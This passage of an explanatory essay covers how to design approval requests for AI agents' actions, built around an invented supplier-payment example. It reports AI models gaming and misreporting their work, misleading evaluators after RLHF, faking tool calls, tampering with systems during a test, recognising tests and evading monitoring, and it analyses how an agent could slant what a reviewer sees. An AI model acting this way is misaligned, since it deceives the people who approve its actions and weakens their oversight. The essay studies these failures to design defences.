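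In other respects, people may be better suited to approving actions than to checking facts. The reviewer often knows what the agent was supposed to do, or remembers a conversation that was never recorded. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people alone outperformed the AI alone (*g* = 0.46). Someone asked to approve an airport lounge pass has an advantage over the AI because they know whether they wanted one, but a clerk judging an unfamiliar bank account does not.

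In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research, which is close to the choice between approving a payment and holding it. But they had up to five minutes per claim, and the predictions they saw were wrong half of the time, so the results don't reflect approval fatigue. Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment is closer to the real task, but it varied only the facts and their arrangement, so it doesn't show what a rationale would add.

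### What to put in the request

The agent should leave out its recommendation, because it gives the reviewer nothing to check and the proposal already makes the agent's preference clear. A verdict combined with reasoning or a confidence score also misled people in Jain and colleagues' study. The agent should also leave out statements such as "90% confident that you should approve", because they are recommendations with a confidence score.

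The plain statement of what the action will do, such as "This deletes 212 files," should stay because it isn't an argument for the action, unlike "these files are no longer needed."

A rationale is worth including when the reviewer could not otherwise tell why the agent chose this action over another, for example when it picked one of three hotels. It should then be short, labelled as the agent's own, and placed below the evidence. Each step should link to a record that could show it to be wrong. For the payment, it might read:

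> **The agent's reasoning (not verified):** The invoice matches the order, so I concluded that €48,200 is due. I took the new account number from the email. I found no other record linking this account to the supplier.

The last sentence serves the same purpose as the blue line in the maze, because it marks where the agent's reasoning goes beyond the records. The agent might not write such a sentence reliably, but software can produce a version of it by searching the supplier's records for the account number and printing "No match" if the number isn't there.

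## Showing the case against and asking for the reviewer's own judgement

Even without a rationale or recommendation, a request biases the reviewer towards approval. Designers have tried to correct this by showing reasons against the action beside the reasons for it, or by asking for the reviewer's own judgement before revealing the proposal.

### Arguments on both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 crowdworkers check 20 claims each, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The study split the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had found. A third read a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, and a fourth read both the explanation and the passages. The last group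 read two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

People who read an explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for those who read the search passages. The two groups were about equally accurate (74% and 73%, against 59% with no help). But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and accuracy on those claims was very different.

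| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Showing both sides removed most of that harm but lowered accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. In both cases, accuracy with the two-sided format did not differ significantly from accuracy with search passages.

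On these numbers, arguing both sides leads to more correct answers than a single explanation only if the AI is right less than about 60% of the time. If one approval request in a hundred is bad and reviewers respond as these participants did, the two-sided format still results in less total harm than a single explanation when a bad approval does more than about 66 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

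The participants' written reasons show why two arguments were no better than the passages. About 42% of the reasons were that one side sounded more convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The paragraph in favour repeated "third" and the paragraph against gave "fifth", so a reader with no other information had to guess which number ChatGPT had made up. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also did better with evidence alone than with opposing arguments.

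### Debates between AI advisers

In a debate, each side can answer the other, which might expose an invented number. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, both given sources, argued over a factual claim for three rounds while the participant asked them questions. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Each task took about 11 minutes.

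The newest test is larger and used more obscure subjects, such as mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. A debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Starting accuracy was low by design, since about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

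The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but even after a debate, people did only modestly better than guessing. The comparison with the single adviser is also weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

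Pooling judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Replacing the people with a cheaper model is risky, because the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

Both experiments compared debate with an adviser that was wrong about half the time, whereas an agent's proposals are usually right. Recchia and colleagues came closer to this in a separate experiment with 192 people, in which the AI's own answer was right on three out of four questions. Everyone questioned a chatbot before answering, and half first read arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to be reliable.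 Someone who accepted the AI's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time.

The AI swayed people less if they had read both arguments. Talking to the chatbot multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not read both. When the AI was wrong, those who had read both were more accurate, although this comparison was exploratory. But their final probabilities were further from the truth on average. Seeing a good argument for each answer seems to have made people doubt the AI more without helping them judge which of its answers to doubt.

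### Critiques by a second model

A critique lists faults in a piece of work without arguing for a rival answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model, but notes that the task was fairly simple. Readers can also check each alleged flaw by comparing the summary with its source text.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people judge an AI's critique of its own answer. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, the AI answered 46.1% correctly. People who assessed those answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed the AI's critiques were right 56.3%. On an English test, assessing a critique was also quicker than answering, taking people 15.5 minutes instead of 22.4, though that is still far too long for most approvals.

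Showing reviewers the same critique can also make their judgements more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission and rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial of four people is weak evidence, but an office that asks two reviewers to check a payment independently should not give both of them the same critique before they answer.

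### When an objection helps

An opposing case is most useful when it includes a fact the reviewer lacks. In the earlier work surveyed by Carro and colleagues, debates helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly. An accounts agent can search the portal, the call log and years of payments, so its objections may well include something the reviewer doesn't know.

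A language model can write an objection to anything. If every request carries two objections and one request in a hundred is bad, then 198 of every 200 objections concern harmless actions. Printing them in the same type as the reasons in favour suggests that the case is evenly balanced when it usually isn't. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate made people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject good advice. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing people counter-arguments only when they trusted the AI highly reduced overreliance. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it left people worse off than showing none.

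An approval request should therefore include an objection only if it cites a record that conflicts with the action or a rule the action would break. It should also name the check that would answer the objection. If the software finds nothing of that kind, it should list the records it searched and leave the space empty. The two strongest objections to the supplier payment meet this standard:

> The new account number comes only from an email, and nobody has confirmed who sent it. The supplier portal still lists the old account, and a thief would send the same email. Our rule is to telephone the supplier before paying a changed account, but the log has no record of a call. Calling the number already on file would check the new account and satisfy the rule.

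Alongside the reasons to suspect the change, the agent should give the best reason to think it is genuine, which is that 36 of the last 40 emailed changes were. It should leave out "€48,200 is a large sum", since that is equally true of every legitimate payment of that size.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more systematic way to look for the case against a conclusion. In analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, an analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, compares each piece of evidence with each explanation, and tries to rule explanations out. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who developed the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

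For the supplier payment, the comparison might look like this:

| Record | The supplier changed banks | The supplier changed banks but mistyped the number | A thief wrote the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with new details | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Invoice matches order | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No call in the log | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Portal lists the old account | Counts slightly against | Counts slightly against | Fits |

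The table shows at a glance that three of the four records fit both an honest change and a fraud. The possibility of a mistyped number is also easy to overlook until someone has to list alternatives. The caller should read the whole account number aloud, because asking "Did you change banks?" would not catch that mistake.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. Dhami (2019) finds its popularity surprising given how little research supports it, and notes that its conclusions can depart from those of probability theory when some explanations are much likelier than others to begin with. The payment is such a case. ACH favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which here is the thief. But past emails put the odds at 9 to 1 that a change is genuine. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the portal still shows the old account in 60% of genuine changes and in all frauds. The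 odds become

9 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84% that the change is genuine

The method would point to the less likely explanation. (Even at 84%, the reviewer should still hold the payment until someone has called.)

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence that varied in source reliability and credibility, much as an agent's evidence does. Participants who used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave no more coherent probabilities than those who did not. In an earlier comparison of intelligence analysts, those with recent ACH training were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. An agent can still use ACH to list possible explanations and look for records that distinguish between them, but it should not present the explanation with the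 fewest pieces of evidence against it as the most likely.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the proposal gives them something to compare the proposal with. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick, automatic decisions and makes people think. Doctors use others, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

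*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The simple designs showed people its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion and then revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it.

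| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Simple designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accepted its choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| People picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing people to think reduced their overreliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse than people with no AI to mislead them. Across all the questions, people were about equally accurate with the simple and forcing designs (56% and 57%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

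People rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. An office that chooses between screens by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the less safe one.

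Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the ingredient and its replacement correct from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone, so the inequality appeared only in the harder, two-part decision.

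Later experiments have not consistently repeated this success. The questions that Ghosh and colleagues asked about AI plans brought no reliable gain. Participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, although it was the less effective one. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who were just given the AI's answer with an explanation. The researchers suspect that the argument against the person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

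A similar problem appeared in the debate experiments, where Rahman and colleagues had everyone record an answer before hearing from the AI. In 140 sessions, a person who had started with the right answer then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, and the person switched about half of the time. Once a reviewer has written down a view, the agent should show the records that conflict with it but not argue back.

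### A first diagnosis in pathology

American pathologists already use software that runs after they have made their own judgement. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Galen Second Read, a program that looks for prostate cancer in images of biopsies. According to the clearance document (FDA, 2025), the program is for cases that a pathologist has initially diagnosed as benign. If it finds suspicious tissue, it flags the slide and marks the area on a heat map. The pathologist can then change the diagnosis, reject the flag or order more tests. The same document describes an older product, Paige Prostate, which starts only after the pathologist has finished their review and diagnosis.

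This order comes from each product's approved use, not a general law. The federal rule for such software, reproduced in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires a study of users working with and without the software, and labels stating that it is an aid, but does not specify who must look first.

In a study of the AI software Paige Prostate, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without it. The FDA reports that the software improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% on average and did not affect their reading of benign slides. This supports using the software, but it can't show that pathologists do better when they diagnose before seeing the AI's result, because all of them formed a view first.

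Galen Second Read also saves time, and an approval system could copy its method. It checks only cases the pathologist has called benign, where a mistake means a missed cancer, and flags a case for a second look only when it finds possible cancer. An office could let the reviewer decide first, then hold each approved payment briefly and return it only if a record conflicts with the approval. Most reviewers would then see no extra screen. But the software can't return a case if it has missed the problem too.

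### Matching the remedy to the stakes

No experiment has tested either remedy on people approving an agent's actions, so any recommendation has to rely on evidence from related tasks. The debate time below comes from Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and the shorter times are rough estimates.

| Kind of action | What to add to the request | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, or little to lose | Nothing | None |
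| Hard to undo, with a moderate loss | One or two objections based on records | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Hard to undo, with a large loss | The reviewer's own answer first, then the proposal and any objections | About a minute |
| A large loss, and no available check would settle the matter | A debate, with several people answering separately | About 11 minutes per person |

Asking for a first answer works only if the reviewer can give one without the agent's help. For the supplier payment, the screen could show the supplier's file with the question "Which account should receive this payment?" The clerk would choose the old account, and the screen would then show that the agent has proposed a different one. A clerk asked which of 212 unfamiliar files to delete could only guess. For that request, it is more useful to show the objections, for example that someone opened nine of the files this week.

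If an office requires reviewers to give a first answer on every request, they will soon answer carelessly, so it should require one only for the few actions in the third row.

Debate would be a poor way to check this payment. Two advisers could argue for 11 minutes about whether the email sounds genuine, when a shorter phone call would settle it. Debate suits questions that nobody can look up. For example, two of the company's lawyers might disagree about whether a contract allows it to publish a customer's data.

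## Guarding against an agent that shapes what the reviewer sees

Records, objections and a first answer from the reviewer help only if the reviewer sees the relevant facts. An agent that chooses which facts to show can mislead without writing anything false. Suppose the first request for the €48,200 had read: "An email gives new bank details for this supplier. Its invoice matches our order in full, and payment is due today." Every sentence would be true, but the reviewer might still approve a payment to a thief.

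### True statements that mislead

A request can slant a decision in at least six ways. The examples here continue the invented payment.

| Form | In the payment request | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It mentions the matching invoice but not the supplier portal | A record that such requests normally include is missing |
| Order | The portal's old account number comes last, after nine details that match | Facts about the debt come before facts about the account |
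| Framing | The title is "Settle overdue invoice" | The title gives a purpose, not what the software will do |
| Volume | Forty pages of order history surround one email | Most of the material would look the same if the payment were wrong |
| Timing | It arrives ten minutes before the bank's cut-off | The deadline has no source, or the agent's own delay created it |
| Division | Five payments of €9,640 replace one of €48,200 | The same recipient or purpose keeps coming back |

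These signs are reasons to look further, but they don't prove that anything is wrong. There may be an innocent explanation, since some invoices do fall due in the afternoon and some suppliers bill in instalments. Selection is the hardest to notice, because the reviewer has to know what a complete request would contain to see that a record is missing. Division is also difficult to notice, since each small payment may look fine and the person who approved Monday's may never see Thursday's.

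### Error, training and deception

An agent may leave out the portal through ordinary error, because it never searched there or misread what it found. The omission may also be a habit learned in training, since a model trained on people's approval comes to make the choices that win approval more often, whether or not it has anything like an aim to mislead. The omission is deliberate deception only if the agent found the old account number, recognised that it counts against the payment, and left it out to get the payment through.

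The cause of the mistakes matters to whoever has to repair the system. Better search tools reduce errors, but they don't remove a reward for getting approval, and a deliberately deceptive agent could misuse them. A lean towards approval doesn't reveal the cause, because the honest errors that reach a reviewer lean that way too. An agent that wrongly finds a reason against a payment will usually not ask to make it, so the reviewer rarely sees that kind of error.

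A payment to an unconfirmed account should wait whether the agent overlooked the portal or hid it, so the reviewer doesn't have to determine which happened.

### When the agent chooses the test

Economists have worked out how far someone can sway a careful decision-maker just by choosing which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full result. If the prosecutor chooses one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, 60% of cases end in conviction. The judge still does best to convict everyone the investigation implicates, despite knowing how the prosecutor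 designed it.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose 60% of proposed actions are safe, and the reviewer approves only when the chance that an action is safe reaches 90%. The agent wants approval regardless, and it chooses a check that every safe action passes and that a share *u* of unsafe actions also pass. After a pass,

chance that the action is safe = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × *u*)

This equals 90% when *u* is one sixth. Out of 300 requests, 180 are safe and 120 unsafe, and the results are:

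| Evidence | Safe actions approved | Unsafe actions approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A check that reveals the truth | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| The check the agent prefers | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two thirds of all requests now pass. A 90% threshold implies that the harm of a bad approval is nine times the benefit of a good one, so the 20 bad approvals exactly cancel the benefit of the 180 good ones. The reviewer has read 300 requests and is no better off than if they had refused every request. They would also find this hard to notice, because every action they refused really was unsafe.

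No agent could tune a check this finely, but an agent that prefers checks that are easy to pass, such as matching the invoice to the order when the doubt is about the account, shifts the result in the same direction. The reviewer in the model also knows how lenient the check is, which a real reviewer may not. If half of the unsafe actions passed while the reviewer still believed that only one in six did, 240 requests would go through and a quarter of them would be unsafe.

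In most offices, by contrast, nearly all requests are harmless. If 99% of actions are safe and the reviewer's threshold is 90%, the reviewer approves without any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain from persuasion when the other side already does what the sender wants. An agent that only wanted approval would then benefit from withholding anything that might change the reviewer's mind. It would have a reason to pick checks that favor approval only when the stakes raise the threshold above the usual rate of safe actions, as with the €48,200.

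In both situations the remedy is for someone other than the agent to choose the check. The company's telephone rule does this.

### What silence should mean

Unlike the prosecutor, who had to report whatever the investigation found, an agent can often look first and then decide what to mention. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied this situation around 1980, assuming that the informed side may stay silent but can't lie. They concluded that the other side should treat silence as bad news.

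*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) illustrates the argument with a laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. The sender privately sees a number from 0 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. The receiver wants to guess correctly. A sender with a 5 will show it. Silence then means 4 or less, so a sender with a 4 will show that too, and so on down, until only a sender with a 0 has no reason to speak. A receiver who follows this reasoning takes silence to mean 0.

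In the payment case, a reviewer who knows that the agent can search the call log should assume that the agent found no call if its request doesn't mention the log. This works only if the reviewer knows that the log exists and that the agent could have shown it, and a new clerk may know neither.

Even people who know the rules tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, because most never learn which of their approvals were mistakes. The task is harder when the sender has several facts to choose from, because the receiver must then draw conclusions from which facts the sender picked, as *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points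 out.

Vague statements cause a similar problem. In one version of the game that Deversi and colleagues ran, senders could give any range that contained their number. A sender with a 2 would typically report "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, because a sender with a higher number would have given a higher minimum. A naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5. When senders had to give the exact number or nothing, fewer disclosed, but naive receivers made smaller mistakes on average. The gain in accuracy from exact disclosure was not statistically significant across all senders, but it was among those who played in their own interest, which is the behaviour an office should worry about.

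A sender can also hide the truth by making it hard to find. *Complex Disclosure*, an experiment by the same three researchers who studied silence, required senders to tell the truth but let them choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complicated reports more than half of the time and profited from them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The senders in these games were people playing for money, so the results show how readers respond to slanted reports, but not how often an AI agent would send them.

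### Why a request needs "not checked"

Silence is ambiguous when an agent doesn't always look. Suppose that 90 of 100 emailed changes of bank account are genuine, that the agent checks half of them against a source that always reveals the truth, and that it mentions only favourable results. The requests then divide as follows:

| What happened | Genuine | Fraudulent | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
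| Checked, account confirmed | 45 | 0 | "Confirmed" |
| Checked, account contradicted | 0 | 5 | Nothing |
| Not checked | 45 | 5 | Nothing |

The reviewer sees 55 requests that don't mention the check, and 45 of them (82%) are genuine. A reviewer who infers nothing from the omission will believe 90% are. If the agent checked nine requests in ten, only 9 of the 19 requests that don't mention the check would be genuine (47%). How much the omission should lower a reviewer's confidence therefore depends on how often the agent runs the check, which reviewers rarely know.

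If the agent has to fill in a fixed field with "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not checked", the reviewer no longer has to work out the agent's habits. The reviewer can refuse the five contradicted requests at once. The other 50 each still have a 90% chance of being genuine, and the reviewer knows which check to ask for.

This fails if the agent fills in the field. An agent that had searched and disliked the result could enter "not checked", which would hide the result just as saying nothing would. Software should set the value from the trusted record, which shows whether the search ran and what it returned. The field should also be compulsory, because fewer senders in the experiment disclosed anything once they had to be exact.

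### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to score well with the second. The ratings measure what people approve, which may differ from what is correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged output from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

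| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the newly trained model's work.

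Several of these changes match the forms of slant described above. The trained models defended wrong answers with better-sounding evidence, which they picked out or invented, and with more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to spot.

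When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the earlier reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

The experiment's models had about seven billion parameters, were much less capable than current ones, and answered questions rather than acting as agents, so we can infer little from its percentages about an agent in 2026. The mechanism is still relevant because an approval system produces a long list of requests marked "approved" or "refused", and a company that trained its agent on that list would be teaching it to win approval.

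### How often agents misreport their work

A more recent study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), examined what agents write about their own work. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the log. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. They also planted defects to find out whether unopened files mattered.

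| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It left files unopened and disclosed this | 152 | 76.8% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they misled the reader by silence or by a false claim. They openly admitted the gap in the other 152 incomplete runs. Of the 988 runs without such an admission, the agent had opened every file in only 366 (37%). The agents that disclosed gaps missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the work was unfinished.

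The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Of the reports from Grok-4.6's 82 incomplete runs, 8 contained a false claim and 54 didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5's reports never left out the review's status, but 36 of 61 falsely described it as complete. A check for false sentences would therefore catch most of Opus's misleading reports but few of Grok's.

These rates come from five demanding tasks, which the researchers shaped partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Reports from ordinary work are somewhat better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

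Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. More than two thirds overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside genuine checks. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned the previous version. The collection includes only claims that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtler ones.

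Developers' own figures look better, but they measure different things. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' tasks, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Misreporting is only one kind of misbehaviour, and the card's summary doesn't give a separate rate for it.

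Almost none of this shows intent. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that doesn't require it, and a model that has learned to sound as if it has finished its work would produce the same results as one that meant to deceive. An incident they cite from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, comes closer to showing intent. OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to beat a test. Expecting someone to inspect their logs, they experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

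Low rates of deception in tests provide only limited reassurance. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo, which tests models for deception, cautioned that Astra often recognises tests, so its low rates of misbehaviour in them are not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in trials, the model sometimes succeeded.

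### Evidence chosen by software

The most direct protection against selective evidence is to take the choice of evidence away from the agent. For each type of action, the office lists which records matter, and software fetches them from the trusted record every time. For a changed bank account, these might be the portal entry, the source of the new number, past payments and the call log. The portal entry then appears in the request even if the agent would have left it out, by accident or on purpose. The incident with the faked tool calls shows why the software should not take these facts from the agent's transcript.

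The list covers only what somebody foresaw, and the agent usually has far more information about the case than the rules account for. The agent should therefore be able to add records in a separate place, but not remove any. It can also influence records before the software reads them, for example by writing to the suspicious address and getting a reassuring reply, so the software should mark any record that the agent created or requested.

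### A second agent as checker

A second agent can look for problems that fixed rules miss. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, that reads a report and the preceding log and compares each claim with the evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims against simply asking the same model, GPT-6 Astra, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were right |
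|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The gain came from the instructions, since the model was the same. FaithDetector looks for particular faults, such as a check of an older version or a conclusion that goes beyond what a test covered. The researchers labelled the test claims themselves, using the ideas behind the detector, so FaithDetector may do less well elsewhere.

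The share of correct alarms will also fall where agents are more honest. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful and that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the sound ones. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, then

share of alarms that are right = (0.02 × 0.870) ÷ (0.02 × 0.870 + 0.98 × 0.022) ≈ 0.45

More than half of the alarms would be false, and reviewers would learn to ignore them.

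A larger gap is that the detector examines only the claims a request makes, so it misses what the request leaves out. The slanted payment request at the start of this section would pass, because each of its sentences is true. A checker for approval requests should also search the records for facts that count against the action, without seeing the agent's request, and then report any that the request omits.

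Using more agents doesn't by itself make reports more honest. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of its review to other agents. The main agent more often opened all the files, but when a review was still incomplete, it failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from such helpers without verifying them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two later Anthropic models, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A checker with that weakness might accept an unsupported statement that the finance director has agreed.

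Two copies of one model may also miss the same cases. If an agent and its checker each miss 20% of frauds, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they fail on exactly the same cases. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and an office can learn how much the mistakes differ only by comparing the two models on cases with known answers.

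### Fixed templates and running totals

A fixed template limits the other forms of slant. If the account number is always on the second line, the agent can't move it below the invoice. If software generates the title from the tool call, the title will be "Pay €48,200 to a new account" whatever the agent thinks the payment is for. Limiting the length and linking to the remaining records keeps the agent from overwhelming the reviewer with material. Exact entries are safer than ranges or summaries, so "Records that contain this account number: 1 (the email)" is better than "supported by company records".

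Each approval request should have a field for the deadline, its source and when the agent could first have asked. If the agent received an invoice on Monday and asked for approval on Friday afternoon, the reviewer can see that the hurry was avoidable. If a request to approve an irreversible action expires, the system should hold the action rather than carry it out by default.

Against division, the software can add up related actions:

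running total = this payment + all payments to the same account in the past 30 days

The rule for when a person must review a payment should use this total. On the fourth payment of €9,640, the reviewer would see €38,560 and the three earlier approvals. The same method works for the number of files an agent has deleted or the number of people it has given access to. The method depends on recognising related actions, which is easy when they share an account number and much harder when they share only a purpose. A wider definition of "related" catches more, but it also groups ordinary business together and sends reviewers more requests.

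Templates suit common actions. They will have few useful fields for a request that nobody anticipated, so reviewers will again rely mostly on the agent's free text. Reviewers will also get used to seeing "not checked", so a missing check that matters should block the action automatically.

### Random audits

An auditor investigates a request afresh, using the trusted record to decide which facts bear on the action before reading what the agent presented. Reading the agent's account first would expose the auditor to the same slant as the reviewer. The system should draw a random sample of requests to audit after the agent has submitted them, so that the agent can't know which ones the auditor will examine. The sample should also include actions that reviewers refused and ones that the agent dropped, since approved requests alone would give a biased picture of the agent's mistakes.

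If a share *s* of requests is slanted and an auditor recognises every case,

chance of finding at least one in *n* audits = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Audits find common problems quickly but can take a long time to find rare ones. If 37% of requests had a problem, as with the programming reports, five audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% did, it would take 299 audits to have a 95% chance. An office that handles 40 such requests a week and audits one in ten would need almost a year and a half to do that many.

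Audits therefore reveal habits well but often miss rare events. They also happen too late to stop the payment being audited. An office can partly make up for this by auditing every request whose possible loss exceeds a set amount before the agent acts, and randomly sampling the rest afterward. The auditor still sees only what the logs contain.

### Training that does not reward approval

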